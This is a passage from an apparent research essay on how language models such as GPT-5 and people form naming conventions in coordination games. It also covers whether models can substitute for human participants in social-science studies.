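Pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 copies both formed conventions. People shortened their descriptions from about 20 words to 6, and mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater". The GPT-5 copies kept writing nearly 60 words about shapes and angles, but reused more of each other's wording than people did. When a person was paired with GPT-5, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not take up. GPT-5 was also no more likely to reuse its wording when the person had understood it the last time.

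Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use analogies and shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and mixed pairs made somewhat more correct choices but still did clearly worse than pairs of people. The researchers suggest that partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they see. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about focal points. If different options stand out to models and people, the two may fail to coordinate when they can't communicate much.

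Giving such an agent the Tolerance Principle would not solve this problem. In a simple naming game, an agent that joins a group of people does best by tallying their choices and matching the name they are most likely to use, whatever rule they follow. The threshold could still help it predict their choices. If people do commit at eight out of twelve, an agent that keeps changing its own choice makes its partners take longer to settle.

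Several copies of one model could also sway a group that has no convention yet. A group of 24 people typically comes up with dozens of names. If six of the players were copies of a model that all favoured the same name, that name would make up about a quarter of the first round's proposals, giving it a large head start over any name a person invented.

### Models as stand-ins for people

Social scientists increasingly use language models in place of human participants, and Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang criticise this practice. Their warning about this practice seems right, even if the reasons go beyond optimizing. Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat their agents as proxies for people. An abstract published by the American Economic Association reports that language models trading in a simulated market varied less in their strategies than people do, and did not reliably produce the large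 price bubbles that people create.

The language models in Bin Tareaf's experiments resembled people mainly at the start of a game. When groups could contribute to a shared pool, eight of eleven models began close to the human average, but none ended close to it. A simpler program, which contributes more when others do, reduced its contributions from 48% of its money to 7%, much as people do. A simple program can therefore be a better stand-in for people than a language model for studying how behaviour changes over time, but only if it follows a suitable rule. Another program, which learned from its own rewards, reduced its contributions by only three percentage points.

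More capable models may not be better stand-ins for people either. The research reviewed in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests that models can match people's average behaviour but become more deterministic as they become more capable. This loss of variety could matter a great deal for conventions, because a committed minority of 25% wins over threshold followers much faster than it does best repliers. If people do sample before they commit, a researcher who simulated them with models that always pick the leading name would wrongly conclude that the minority was making no progress.
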